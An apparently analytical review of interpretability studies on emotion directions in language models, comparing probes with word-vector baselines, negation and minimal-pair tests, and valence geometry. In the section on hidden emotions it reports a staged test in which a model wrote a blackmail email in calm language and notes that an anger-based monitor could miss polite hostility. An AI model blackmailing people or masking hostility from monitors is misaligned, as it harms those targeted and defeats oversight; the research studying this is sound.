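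The nearest-average method, which assigns each text to the emotion whose mean hidden state is closest, does slightly worse than counting words. Contrastive directions are computed from the same kind of means. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because both word baselines are trained classifiers and the nearest-average method only computes means. But it suggests that a contrastive direction might do no better than a word counter, even at a layer where a trained probe does better.

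The gap also depends on which emotions the classifier has to tell apart. For sadness and hope, a probe was right 97.5 percent of the time and TF-IDF 88.1 percent. For "afraid" and "terrified", the probe scored 60.3 percent and TF-IDF 61.4, where guessing would give 50. People probably choose between those two labels partly by taste, which limits how accurate any method can be. "Angry" and "furious" are also separate categories, so labels like these may lower the best probe's overall score and narrow its lead.

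These descriptions often name the emotion, which makes the baseline hard to interpret. At least three of the ten published examples contain "scared", "pissed" or "thankful". Bollepally and colleagues therefore measure how well emotion words and situational vocabulary together predict the emotion. If they masked the emotion words, the word baselines' performance might drop more than the probe's, which would increase the model's advantage.

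### Two other comparisons on the same texts

The closest comparison in Barenholtz's study concerns pain. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a pain direction from 25 open models and reported that it separated painful situations from matched controls. In an independent review, surface features such as keywords separated them with an AUROC of at most 0.73, and the review concluded that the separation was not lexical. On the same sentences, Barenholtz's word averages reached 0.85 to 0.88. A failed keyword test is therefore weak evidence against word associations, and the same applies to Keeman's word lists.

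The language models still did better, at 0.91 to 1.00, though these figures come from the best of many layers in each model. On a second set of sentences, the models scored 0.85 to 0.94 and the averaged word vectors 0.77 to 0.80. The gap was clearest when the comparison texts described intense positive experiences. The word vectors' pain direction separated these texts from descriptions of pain with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.71, whereas Tagliabue and colleagues report that every language model separated them. They don't give the models' values, so we don't know how much better the models did.

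Hollowell built emotion directions from the full set of 205,200 stories for 171 emotions, using averages of the static input vectors that Gemma starts with before any layer runs. He compared them with directions built the same way from the hidden states at layer 31. Much of the arrangement of emotions at layer 31 was already present in the input vectors. The directions for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960 before the first layer and 0.987 at layer 31. The main axis correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.48 before the first layer and 0.72 at layer 31.

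Arousal, by contrast, correlated with the second axis at only 0.18 before the first layer, compared with 0.67 at layer 31. Hollowell concludes that the network's layers have to build the representation of arousal. That may be too strong, because he tested the input vectors for arousal only along the second axis. In Gemma's early layers, he found that arousal aligns better with the first or third axis, and the same could be true of the input vectors. A regression that predicts arousal from all their dimensions would test this.

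Hollowell's comparison shows how the 171 directions are arranged relative to one another, but not how well either set identifies the emotion of a story. Two sets could have nearly the same arrangement and still differ greatly in how often they identify a text's emotion correctly. The missing experiment is to extract directions from a language model using Ogunlana's 709 stories, with the same topics held out, and compare the AUROC with Barenholtz's 0.84 to 0.88.

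### Does the baseline explain what the model does?

Even an equal score would not show that the model relies on word associations. Two methods can reach the same answers in different ways, as when one student solves an equation and another remembers the answer. Barenholtz agrees and claims only that successful decoding doesn't by itself show whether language models have internal models of the world.

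For places, Barenholtz tested more directly how much the two kinds of representation share. He fitted a linear map from static vectors to Llama's hidden states and removed the part of the hidden states that the map could predict. The share of variance in latitude that a probe could explain fell from 88 percent to between 27 and 39 percent. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions made almost no difference.

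Repeating this for emotions could give a misleading result. Suppose a model works out from the whole story that a widow is grieving and represents this along one direction. Static vectors also predict grief, so removing what the linear map predicts would take out part of the activity along that direction. The probe would then do worse even though the model had used more than word associations. Barenholtz notes that a similar ambiguity arises for places because both kinds of representation carry information about which country a place is in.

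Another reply to Barenholtz is that people use associations too. A reader who reads about an urn and an untouched plate infers a death partly because urns are associated with death. It would be unreasonable to expect a language model to recognise grief without such associations. The question is whether the model can override them when the situation calls for it, as a reader does on learning that the urn is for sale.

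The baseline of averaged word vectors can't reproduce the causal effects of steering with a "desperate" direction, because it has no outputs to steer. Situational vocabulary may still contribute to those effects, since Sofroniew and colleagues report that the direction promotes "bankrupt" as well as "desperate" and "urgent".

### Texts on which word averages must fail

Any method that averages static word vectors will fail on some texts, however good the vectors are. The simplest examples are texts that differ only in word order, such as "Maria betrayed Anna. Anna sat down in the kitchen" and "Anna betrayed Maria. Anna sat down in the kitchen". Anna is probably angry or hurt in the first and may feel guilty in the second. Because the two texts contain the same words, they have the same average and the same score on every direction. If a language model's anger direction gives the first text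 a higher score, as expected, that score must depend on more than the average.

Adding "not" to both sentences does change their averages, but it can't reverse which one scores higher. If "he is dead" scores higher for grief than "he is alive", then "he is not dead" must also score higher than "he is not alive", because the only difference within each pair is still the vector for "dead" versus the vector for "alive".

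Replacing "two" with "twenty" shifts a word average by the same amount in any two sentences of equal length. A desperation score based on that average therefore can't rise for "we are twenty months behind on rent" and fall for "we have twenty months of rent saved", even though the larger number makes the first situation worse and the second better.

A test that uses only one of these sentences would be much weaker. If the vector for "twenty" happened to lie closer to words about debt than the vector for "two" does, that association alone would raise the score. Sofroniew and colleagues' scenarios with rising doses of a painkiller vary a quantity while keeping the wording almost the same. Barenholtz accepts that averaged vectors can't test these scenarios properly. The scenarios would be most informative alongside others where a larger number is good news.

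A model could still pass such tests by using associations with whole phrases. The phrase "not dead" may often occur near words for relief, and a model could learn this without working out what the negation means. Unusual sentences reduce this possibility because the model is less likely to have learned associations for the whole phrase.

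## Do emotion directions follow the meaning when the wording barely changes?

Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 often follow the meaning. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed one word or number in a message, the directions' scores shifted as the new meaning would suggest, mainly in later layers. However, most of this evidence comes from a few chosen prompts and appears only in graphs, and some of the scores may reflect the reply the model was about to write.

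### Why near-identical texts are a strong test

If emotion directions track only vocabulary, any difference in score between two texts that differ in one word must come from that word or from phrases that contain it. This explanation is plausible when "accepted" changes to "rejected", but much less plausible when "1" changes to "8".

The token at which researchers measure the scores also matters. At the changed word, a difference in scores can come directly from the word itself. At a later token that both texts share, the difference must come from earlier in the text, but the model may only have carried forward the changed word's positive or negative sentiment.

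### Twelve messages that imply an emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues first ran a weaker test with twelve messages to an assistant, each evoking one emotion without naming it. In the message for "afraid", for example, someone is breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. They compared each direction with the hidden state at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. They report that the matching directions responded strongly, but they show this in a heat map and don't say how often the matching direction scored highest.

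Several of the messages contain charged phrases. The one for "loving" includes "grateful", which is one of the 171 emotions. The one for "guilty" includes "I feel terrible", and the one for "angry" ends with "I want to scream". Others contain situational vocabulary such as "eviction notice" and "passed away". The messages also differ in almost every word, so a word average might identify many of the emotions too. The result is evidence against the idea that each direction responds only to its own emotion word, but it does little to show whether the directions respond to situational vocabulary.

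Hollowell ran the same twelve messages through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, and the matching direction did not score highest for any of them. Some directions scored high on every message, which hid the differences between messages. After Hollowell subtracted each direction's average score over the twelve messages, the matching direction ranked in the top 15 of 171 for every message. By chance, this would happen for about one message. He chose this correction after the planned test had failed, so he treats the result as tentative.

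Hollowell also read the last token of the user's message instead of the colon. He calls that token the weaker position, based on correlations that measure how well each token predicts the emotion in the reply. These correlations don't show which token better reflects the emotion in the message, so the choice of token may not explain the failure.

### Changing only a number

For a stricter test, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote templates in which only a number changes. One template is "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with doses from safe to dangerous. The directions' scores, measured at the colon before the reply, varied with the number. They conclude that the directions track the meaning of the prompt rather than surface patterns in its words or numbers. They present these results as graphs, without a statistical test.

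They examined a similar message in more detail. A user feels "really great" after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, reports that the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. In late layers, the message with the larger dose scored higher on the "terrified" direction. Early layers showed no clear difference at the digit that changed, which is some evidence that "8" isn't more frightening than "1" on its own.

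This test is the most informative because both versions are worded cheerfully and contain no word for fear, so neither emotion words nor the overall sentiment of the vocabulary can explain the difference. Associations with whole phrases could still explain it, because text about overdoses probably mentions doses like 8,000 mg near words such as "emergency". We could make this explanation less likely by keeping the drug and dose the same and changing only whether the user took 8,000 mg over four days or four hours.

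The result also casts some doubt on the idea that the direction tracks an emotion in the text, since the user is delighted rather than terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the score as the model's assessment of the situation. The direction could also be responding to danger, whether or not anyone is afraid. A story about a confident climber who enjoys a dangerous route would help separate danger from terror.

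### From single words to context

Sofroniew and colleagues followed the scores through the layers in four tests, including the Tylenol message. The table describes what their graphs show.

| What changes | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| "Hard" or "good" before an identical sentence | Large difference at the changed word, little in the shared sentence | Difference continues into the shared sentence and is pronounced at the colon before the reply |
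| 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol | No clear difference at the changed digit | "Terrified" is higher for the larger dose, especially at the colon |
| "Feeling X" or "not feeling X" | Similar scores at the emotion word | Score stays high without "not" and falls to near zero with it |
| Which of two people the text mentions again | Low scores for that person's emotion | That person's emotion rises and the other person's stays low |

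In one test, a user who has been married for ten years says things have been either "hard" or "good" lately, then mentions throwing a big anniversary party with friends and live music. The sentence about the party is the same in both versions, but the "happy" direction scores higher on it in late layers after "good", so the late-layer direction can't be responding only to the current word. The size of the effect is less clear, because the text describes a "substantial" difference in the shared sentence, whereas the caption describes a peak at "throwing" and low levels after that.

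This test is also weak evidence against the view that emotion directions track vocabulary, because "hard" and "good" are themselves negative and positive words. The model may have represented the marriage as being in trouble, or it may only have carried the negative sentiment of "hard" into the next sentence. A third version that begins "we've been laughing really hard lately" could help separate these explanations. If the "happy" direction responds to meaning, its score on this version should be closer to its score on the "good" version than on the "hard time" version.

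### Negation

The test with "not" is better evidence against the idea that the directions track emotion words, because the emotion word appears in both versions. A direction that responded to the word regardless of context would stay active after "not", but the late-layer score fell to near zero.

A word average could also produce a drop if "not" itself lowered the "happy" score. To rule this out, we would need to check that "not" lowers the score much more in "not feeling happy" than in "not feeling sleepy".

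How early in the model context affects the scores also depends on the token. At the emotion word, early layers gave similar scores with and without "not". At "now", the last word of the user's statement, early layers already distinguished the two versions. At the colon before the reply, only later layers did.

In 2023, Tigges and colleagues found a similar effect for sentiment in GPT-2 small. They measured the score along a sentiment direction at negated words in 27 examples, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it". Between the first and tenth layers, the score changed sign in 78 to 100 percent of the examples, depending on how they found the direction. It changed sign in 24 of the 27 (89 percent) when they used the difference of means, the method closest to the one used for emotion directions.

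Negation reversed the score in GPT-2 but reduced it to about zero in Claude. If Claude's "happy" direction mainly measured sentiment, we might expect "not feeling happy" to score clearly negative. The comparison is only weak evidence that the direction is more specific than sentiment, because "not feeling happy" may be only mildly negative, while "don't doubt it" is clearly reassuring.

### Two people with different emotions

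Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions. Each scenario continues with a statement that mentions both people again. For example, when "her" referred back to a calm friend, the score for the "calm" direction was low in early layers and rose in later ones.

The results don't fit directions that respond to every emotion word so far, or only to the most recent one. Both emotion words come before both of the later mentions, so in the first case both emotions' directions would be active at each mention, and in the second case the same emotion's direction would be active at both. If the people always reappear in the same order, the model could still match the first person to the first emotion by position, so the test should also reverse the order.

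The model seems to connect each person with the right emotion, but the scenarios name that emotion. At "her", the direction may respond to the concept of calm or to the word "calm", which the model has retrieved from earlier in the text. Describing the friend's slow breathing and steady hands instead would test whether the model can also connect a person with an implied emotion.

Tigges and colleagues used a similar task earlier. Each of their short stories describes how two people feel about parties, says that both are invited to a gala, and ends with one of their names followed by "feels very". The model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous". Changing only the final name can change the right answer, so the words that describe the two attitudes aren't enough to determine it.

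### Do other models show the same pattern?

No one appears to have repeated these layer-by-layer tests on another model. Hollowell could not run them exactly because he had saved projection scores for individual tokens but not the lengths of their hidden states, which the calculation also requires.

Some evidence suggests that the relevant layers would differ between models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, the correlation between the main axis of the emotion directions and human ratings of valence was near zero in the first half of Apertus 8B, but exceeded 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma 4 E4B, the correlation peaked at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on which stories were used. With the stories written by Apertus, it had fallen to near zero by layer 18.

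These figures describe how the directions are arranged, not how they respond to a changed word. The overall arrangement in Gemma stayed fairly similar across layers, so valence information may have moved to other axes rather than disappeared. But a layer two-thirds of the way through, which Sofroniew and colleagues used for most of their results, may not work equally well in every model.

### The flip test for valence

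*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested whether models respond to good and bad outcomes or only to an emotional topic. Venkatesh wrote 100 sets of three prompts. In one set, the user has just been accepted into a dream PhD program, rejected from it, or sent an email about it. The models tested were Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 3B.

He scored the model's likely next words by taking the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" and "wonderful" and subtracting that of words such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry". A set counts as a flip if the score is higher for the good news than for the neutral prompt and lower for the bad news. The table compares the flip rates with how often each kind of news moved the score in the right direction.

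| Model | Good news correct | Bad news correct | Product of the two rates | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79% | 88% | 69.5% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 92% | 86% | 79.1% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 95% | 84.6% | 85% |

Venkatesh compares the flip rates with a chance level of 50 percent, which is too high. A model that responded only to the topic would move the score in the same direction for good and bad news, so it would never produce a flip. If the two scores moved up or down independently at random, the rate would be 25 percent. The evidence that the scores don't just track topic is therefore stronger than he claims. However, the flip rates almost equal the products in the table, so they add little information beyond the two separate success rates.

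A model could pass the test from vocabulary alone, by recognising "accepted" as positive and "rejected" as negative. Some sets make this harder. In one, biopsy results come back either "completely benign" or "positive" with a need for further treatment, so "positive" is bad news. A flip rate for sets like this would be more informative than the overall rate.

Venkatesh also used activation patching to find the layers where the outcome most affected the score. These layers were 14 to 27 percent of the way through the model for bad news and 53 to 66 percent for good news. He suggests that words such as "rejected" may be easy to recognise without much context, which would fit the word-level responses in Claude's early layers. But the flip test measures the model's output and covers only valence, so it can't show whether a direction for anger or fear follows the meaning of a text.

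### The scenario or the coming reply?

Many of the readings from Claude were taken at the colon before the reply, where the model may already be preparing what to write. To separate the user's emotion from the reply's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which the two should differ. In one, a user who has had sharp chest pains for weeks is sure they are nothing to worry about, but a good reply would express concern.

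Scores at the full stop near the end of the message correlated at only 0.11 with scores at the colon. The researchers then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the scores over them. These averages correlated at 0.87 with scores at the colon and at 0.59 with scores at the end of the user's message. The "loving" direction rose at the colon in all eight cases, and it had also responded to all twelve of the earlier messages, including the one about the break-in. The researchers suggest that the model was preparing a caring reply both times.

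The correlation of 0.87 may partly reflect directions such as "loving" that score high on almost any reply. If the calculation combines several directions, as the description suggests, these constant differences between directions would raise the correlation. Subtracting each direction's average first would show how well scores at the colon predict differences between replies.

For the Tylenol message, a high "terrified" score at the colon could therefore reflect a coming warning rather than the scenario itself. Vocabulary could also still explain the score, because the two versions of the message have nearly identical words but their replies probably don't. A reply about 8,000 mg might contain "emergency" and "dangerous", and the direction may respond to those words before the model writes them. The model must still have used the dose to prepare a different reply, but we can't conclude that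 the direction represents an emotion implied by the message.

The scores on the user's tokens are better evidence, because they come before the model has to start its reply. In late layers, these tokens scored higher on the "terrified" direction for the larger dose. These scores may still partly reflect preparation for the reply, since later tokens can use information that the model computes earlier. A cleaner test would be to ask the model for the same reply to both versions, such as a count of the words in the message. If the difference remained, preparation would be a much less likely explanation.

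The model may still represent the user's emotion even when the score at the colon is low. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted more directions from dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly assigned emotion. The directions for the current speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's emotion, and the original story-based directions were closer to the current speaker's. The same pattern held when the speakers were two generic characters, so it isn't specific to users and assistants. When Claude writes a calm reply to an angry user, the user's anger may therefore appear along a different direction.

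### When someone hides an emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues also examined cases in which someone's words don't match their emotion. In one dialogue, Cameron has lost a promotion that would have helped with medical bills. Cameron is privately desperate but calmly tells a coworker that the person who got it will do well.

They first trained a probe on five kinds of dialogue to detect a speaker's emotion, whether or not the speaker showed it. There were 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7 percent of the time. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the tenth of the data held out from training.

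| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

Despite these results, the probe failed on natural documents. Its scores were very low, and the highest-scoring passages contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. Testing on more dialogues from the same source could not reveal this, because they would have the same quirks.

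The probe's accuracy may partly reflect how the researchers made the dialogues. Each dialogue follows an introduction that names the speaker's real emotion, so the probe may be detecting that word in the earlier text. Also, in every condition except the neutral topic, a model wrote the speaker's lines after being told the hidden emotion, and it may have left clues in them. For the neutral topic, the researchers added an introduction to existing dialogues without emotional content. Accuracy was much lower in that condition, which fits the idea that clues in the other dialogues helped the probe.

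They also used contrastive extraction on dialogues in which a speaker hides one emotion and displays another. The 15 emotions gave 210 pairs of hidden and displayed emotions, with 100 dialogues for each pair. The resulting directions had very low cosine similarity with the story-based directions for the same emotions. On natural documents, the new anger direction responded to statements such as "I am not angry" and "it's okay" where the speaker might well be angry. The researchers therefore call these "emotion deflection" directions and don't think they represent a persistent inner emotion.

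When users insulted the assistant, Claude usually replied calmly. The anger-deflection direction was active on these replies, but the ordinary anger direction was not. When users instead described an injustice, such as a scammer taking a grandmother's savings, the anger-deflection direction stayed inactive. In a staged test where the model wrote a blackmail email in measured language, the anger-deflection direction was also high during the email while the ordinary anger direction was low.

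These results suggest that the ordinary anger direction depends more on whether the current text expresses anger than on whether the circumstances would make someone angry. A monitor that used only this direction could therefore miss hostile behaviour in polite language. The results don't show that Claude was concealing an emotion, because a calm reply to an insult doesn't necessarily hide anger.

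Adding the deflection direction might help, but it also responded to some strongly positive messages, such as thanks or praise for the assistant. The researchers can't fully explain this and suggest that another feature of the dialogues may still affect the direction. Repeating the extraction with introductions that describe the circumstances without naming the emotion would at least show how much the direction depends on the emotion word.

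## How much of an emotion direction is only positive versus negative?

Valence (positive versus negative) is the largest single factor in the emotion directions that researchers have examined, but it doesn't explain most of the variation between them. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 2 27B, human ratings of pleasantness can account for only about 14 to 22 percent of that variation. Valence may still affect a direction's score on a particular text more than everything else does.

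### Why joy against sadness is a weak test

Researchers use principal component analysis to find how a set of emotion directions differ. The first component is the axis along which the directions vary most. The second is the axis at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The calculation doesn't use the emotions' meanings, so researchers have to interpret each component afterwards, usually by comparing the emotions' positions on it with human ratings.

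Suppose each direction had only two numbers: (3, 1) for joy, (3, −1) for contentment, (−3, 1) for anger and (−3, −1) for sadness. The variance is 9 along the first number and 1 along the second, so the first principal component accounts for 90 percent of the total. We would call this component valence because it separates the pleasant emotions from the unpleasant ones, and we would call the second arousal because it separates the excited emotions from the calm ones.

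Joy and sadness differ by 6 in valence and 2 in arousal, so valence accounts for 90% of the squared distance between them. An emotion direction that tracked only valence would still separate joyful texts from sad ones, but it couldn't separate sad texts from angry ones. A test of whether a direction tracks a specific emotion should therefore compare emotions that are about equally pleasant or unpleasant, such as anger and fear.

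This problem also occurs in real data. Khan and colleagues trained a classifier only on tweets' eight emotion scores, and it correctly labelled 89 to 91 percent of the tweets as positive or negative.

### The geometry in Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Sofroniew and colleagues applied this analysis to their 171 directions, the first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. This is the valence axis described earlier, which accounts for 26 percent of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with human valence ratings. The second component runs from serene and reflective states to angry or playful ones. It accounts for 15 percent of the variance and correlates at 0.66 with human arousal ratings. Both correlations use only the 45 emotions that also appear in an earlier study of human ratings. In some layers, arousal is spread over the second and third components.

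Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this geometry particularly surprising. They expect that a simple embeddings model, which turns text into vectors, might reveal a similar structure in their stories or even in the emotion words alone. They treat the geometry as a sanity check on their directions.

Hollowell's comparison with Gemma's static input vectors partly confirms their expectation. The first component accounts for 23.1 percent of the variance before any layer has run, nearly as much as the 26.7 percent at layer 31. But its correlation with human valence ratings is lower in the input vectors, at 0.48. Hollowell also cites a 2016 study by Hollis and Westbury in which valence, but not arousal, appeared among the leading components of static word vectors.

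### Where the replications agree

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* and Hollowell's replication used model-written stories without emotion words. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead extracted directions for 27 emotions from human-written Reddit comments in the GoEmotions dataset. They then asked the model itself to rate how pleasant and how intense each emotion is. The table compares the correlations in these studies with those in Claude.

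| Model | Texts | Ratings by | Valence and first component | Arousal and one component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stories by Claude | People | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base version | Stories by Claude | People | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Stories by small models | People | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus 8B | Stories by small models | People | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reddit comments | The model | 0.89 | 0.54 |

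The first two rows come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The others come from each model's best layer, and selecting the best layer biases the values upward. In all five models, the first component is clearly related to valence, in both human writing and model-written fiction. The gap between Claude and Gemma 2 27B could be due to chance, because the 95 percent interval for Gemma's 0.72 runs from 0.54 to 0.85.

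The valence axis appears at different depths in different models. The correlation with valence peaks early in Gemma 4 E4B and then collapses, but only appears in the second half of Apertus. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* also found that the axis can change direction between layers of the same model. In Apertus, on stories it had written itself, no two layers' valence axes had a cosine similarity above 0.49. A valence axis from one layer may therefore be a poor measure of valence in another. Venkatesh found that good and bad news have their strongest effects at different depths, and concludes that valence in these models isn't a single uniform state.

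Arousal is much less consistent. In the two small models, it depended heavily on who wrote the stories. Hollowell's figure of 0.67 is almost the same as Claude's, but he doesn't count arousal as replicated because the result depends on the layer and the set of emotions. When he repeated the analysis on only the 45 emotions with human ratings, arousal no longer lined up with the second component.

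That verdict on whether Gemma represents arousal seems a little strict to me. At layer 31, the best combination of the second and third components correlates with arousal at 0.75, which suggests that the information is present but doesn't stay on one axis. The two components explain similar shares of the variance, 13.4 and 11.6 percent, so a small change in the set of emotions could easily rotate them.

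### What share lies outside valence?

The first component accounts for about a quarter of the variance, but it isn't identical to valence. To estimate the share that valence ratings account for, we can multiply each component's share of the variance, $p_i$, by its squared correlation with the ratings, $r_i^2$, and add up the results:

$$\text{share due to valence} = \sum_i p_i r_i^2 .$$

In Claude, the difference between positive and negative accounts for roughly 17 to 22 percent of the variance. The first component contributes 0.26 × 0.81² = 0.17. The squared correlations can add up to at most 1, which leaves at most 0.34 for the other components. Each of those accounts for at most 15 percent of the variance, so together they add at most 0.05. The same calculation for Gemma 2 27B gives 14 to 19 percent. These figures are rough because the correlations cover only 45 of the 171 emotions, and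 errors in the ratings would lower the correlations.

The calculation also casts doubt on Hollowell's conclusion that valence dominates least in layers 27 to 34. The first component's share rises to 43 percent at layer 10 and falls to about 27 percent in those later layers, but its correlation with valence averages 0.74 there, compared with only 0.48 in layers 12 to 21. Multiplying average shares by squared average correlations gives about 8 percent for the earlier layers and 15 percent for the later ones. The first component is larger in the earlier layers, but much of it may be something other than valence.

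Some of the remaining variance distinguishes unpleasant emotions from one another. When Hollowell sorted the directions into ten groups by similarity, he got separate groups for anger, fear, guilt and low mood. The anger group was especially distinct. On average, 95 percent of the ten nearest neighbours of an emotion in that group were also in it. If the directions encoded only valence, equally unpleasant emotions would lie together. This result therefore rules out the strictest version of the valence account, in which an anger direction is only a negativity direction.

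Much of the separation between anger, fear and guilt could come from the words that accompany them, so what remains of an emotion direction beyond positive versus negative isn't necessarily implied emotion. Hollowell grouped the directions built from static input vectors and compared that grouping with the one from layer 31, using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The score was 0.48. Repeating the layer-31 grouping from different random starting points gave scores between 0.47 and 1, with an average of 0.69, so the static grouping agreed about as well as the least similar repeats did.

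Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found even more variation outside the leading axes. They trained a classifier for each pair of emotions on hidden states from GoEmotions comments and used its accuracy as the distance between the two emotions. The resulting arrangement matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B. To measure how many axes it needs, they used the participation ratio,

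$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along axis $i$. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies on one axis and 10 if ten axes share it equally. It was about 17 for the 20 emotions in Gemma and between 9 and 14 for the 16 emotions in Mistral. By the same measure, Hollowell's 171 directions must score between about 6 and 10, given the shares of their first three components.

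The high figure for Gemma probably reflects how Choi and Weber measured distance. The pairwise classifiers were right more than 90 percent of the time on average, so most emotions were about equally far apart, and a set of equally distant points needs almost as many axes as there are points. The classifiers' accuracy is more informative than that figure, because hidden states that carried only valence couldn't separate emotions that are equally unpleasant. However, Choi and Weber kept only comments that the model had labelled correctly, about 19 percent for Gemma, and these may be the ones with the most obvious wording.

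### A small share of variance can still dominate a score

These percentages describe how the directions differ from one another, so they depend on which emotions are listed. A list of synonyms for joy and sadness would have a much larger valence component than a list of different kinds of anger. An individual direction may also contain more or less valence than the average.

A text's score also depends on its hidden states, so a small part of a direction can dominate the score if hidden states vary enough along it, as in the earlier example with an axis for computer code. Even if valence made up only a quarter of an anger direction's squared length, a monitor based on that direction could mostly detect negative text.

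To tell whether this happens in practice, we would need to know how much hidden states vary along each axis on realistic text. The studies in the table instead report how the directions themselves vary.

### A valence axis from nine emotions

A few emotional stories are enough to find an axis that sorts film reviews by sentiment. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a story of one to three sentences for each of nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, inspiration, joy, tenderness and neutral. None of the stories names its own emotion. In the fear story, for example, someone walking home at night hears footsteps quicken behind them.

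A Qwen model then wrote 50 paraphrases of each story. The researchers ran these through another model, Qwen3 4B, and averaged the last token's hidden states for each category. They used the first component of these nine centroids as the valence axis, oriented so that joy had a positive score.

The researchers then projected sentences from film reviews onto this axis. The projection scores separated positive from negative sentences with an AUROC of 0.832, although the model was given no labels for the reviews. The researchers compare this with 0.837 for a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled sentences, but elsewhere they report 0.951 for such a classifier. Compared with the higher figure, the nine stories work about as well as 80 to 100 labelled sentences, which is still impressive for so little material.

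*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) used the same nine categories, with about 50 separately written paragraphs for each. The AUROC on film reviews was 0.772 for Llama 3 8B and 0.787 for Qwen3 8B. According to Radwan, the first component captures valence because valence accounts for more of the variance in emotional text than anything else.

The choice of categories also makes valence a likely candidate for the largest difference between them, because four are pleasant, four are unpleasant and one is neutral. In the earlier study, the first component accounted for 41 to 58 percent of the variance between categories, depending on the model. This doesn't show that valence is more dominant there than in Claude, because nine categories give at most eight components, and each would account for 12.5 percent even if the variance were spread equally.

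The method doesn't always find valence. When Radwan applied it to recordings of people's brain activity, joy and fear fell at the same end of the first component, so that component looked more like arousal. Radwan and colleagues also tried to build an arousal axis for language models from nine stories, but its scores correlated at no more than 0.06 with arousal ratings of sentences.

### What the nonsense words rule out

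The valence axis might have come from something superficial, such as the sentence structure of the stories. To test this, Radwan and colleagues replaced every content word in the nine stories with a pronounceable nonsense word, but kept the grammar and function words such as "you" and "the". The AUROC on film reviews fell from above 0.83 to about 0.52, close to chance.

This is strong evidence that the axis doesn't come from the stories' syntax or shared template. If it did, the nonsense versions should have produced a similar axis, because they had the same syntax and template.

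The control doesn't rule out word associations, because replacing "footsteps" with a nonsense word removes its associations along with its meaning. An axis built entirely from the associations of words such as "died", "sour" and "flawless" would also disappear if those words were replaced with nonsense. The researchers conclude that the signal lies in semantic content, which is fair only if that includes what individual words contribute on their own.

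A more informative control would keep the content words and shuffle their order. If the AUROC stayed near 0.83, the vocabulary would be enough to produce the axis. Averaging static word vectors over the same stories, as Barenholtz does, would test this without giving the model scrambled text. The film reviews could also include more sentences such as "not a dull moment", where the sentiment of the individual words differs from that of the whole sentence.

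Radwan also built the axis using only the nine emotion words, and the AUROC on Llama 3 8B was 0.50, which is chance level. This counts against the idea that emotion words alone produce the axis, but it doesn't show that single words carry little valence. With one word per category, accidental differences between the words aren't averaged out and may outweigh valence.

Sun and colleagues used regression to combine several components into a valence axis, then scored 44,728 isolated English words on it. The scores correlated at 0.71 with human ratings. Isolated words give no situation from which to infer an emotion, so the axis must respond at least partly to the sentiment of the words themselves. An arousal axis built the same way correlated at only 0.23, and the researchers suggest that arousal depends more on the situation.

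### Both accounts predict a valence axis

In psychology, James Russell's influential model arranges emotions roughly in a circle by valence and arousal. A similar arrangement in a language model might be evidence that the model represents emotions much as people understand them. If it does, valence should be the largest difference between its emotion directions.

But we should expect the same result if the directions mostly reflect general sentiment. As explained earlier, subtracting averages leaves a valence component in the directions, whether or not the model has inferred what anyone feels. We should also expect this result if the directions reflect word associations, since pleasant words tend to occur near other pleasant words. Because all of these accounts predict the result, it gives us little reason to prefer one of them.

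Finding the axis in more models also does little to show what it tracks. Radwan and colleagues found nearly the same axis in six sizes of Qwen3, and looser agreement across model families. Models trained on similar text should agree in this way whether they have learned a concept of emotion, a general sense of sentiment or which words tend to appear together. Even a perfect correlation with human valence ratings would be consistent with all three explanations.

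## What remains after a general sentiment direction is controlled for?

Emotion directions capture more than general sentiment. It is unclear whether the remainder tracks the emotion a text implies, because nobody appears to have run a test that could show this.

Existing scores show that valence can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a test has equally many texts for each of four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions, and an anger direction measures only valence. An anger text will score above every text for the pleasant emotions but above only about half of the texts for the other three unpleasant ones, which gives an AUROC of (4 + 3 × 0.5)/7 = 0.79. If some emotions are more unpleasant than others, individual AUROCs can be higher, but the average over the eight emotions can't exceed 0.79 as long as every projection score comes from the same axis.

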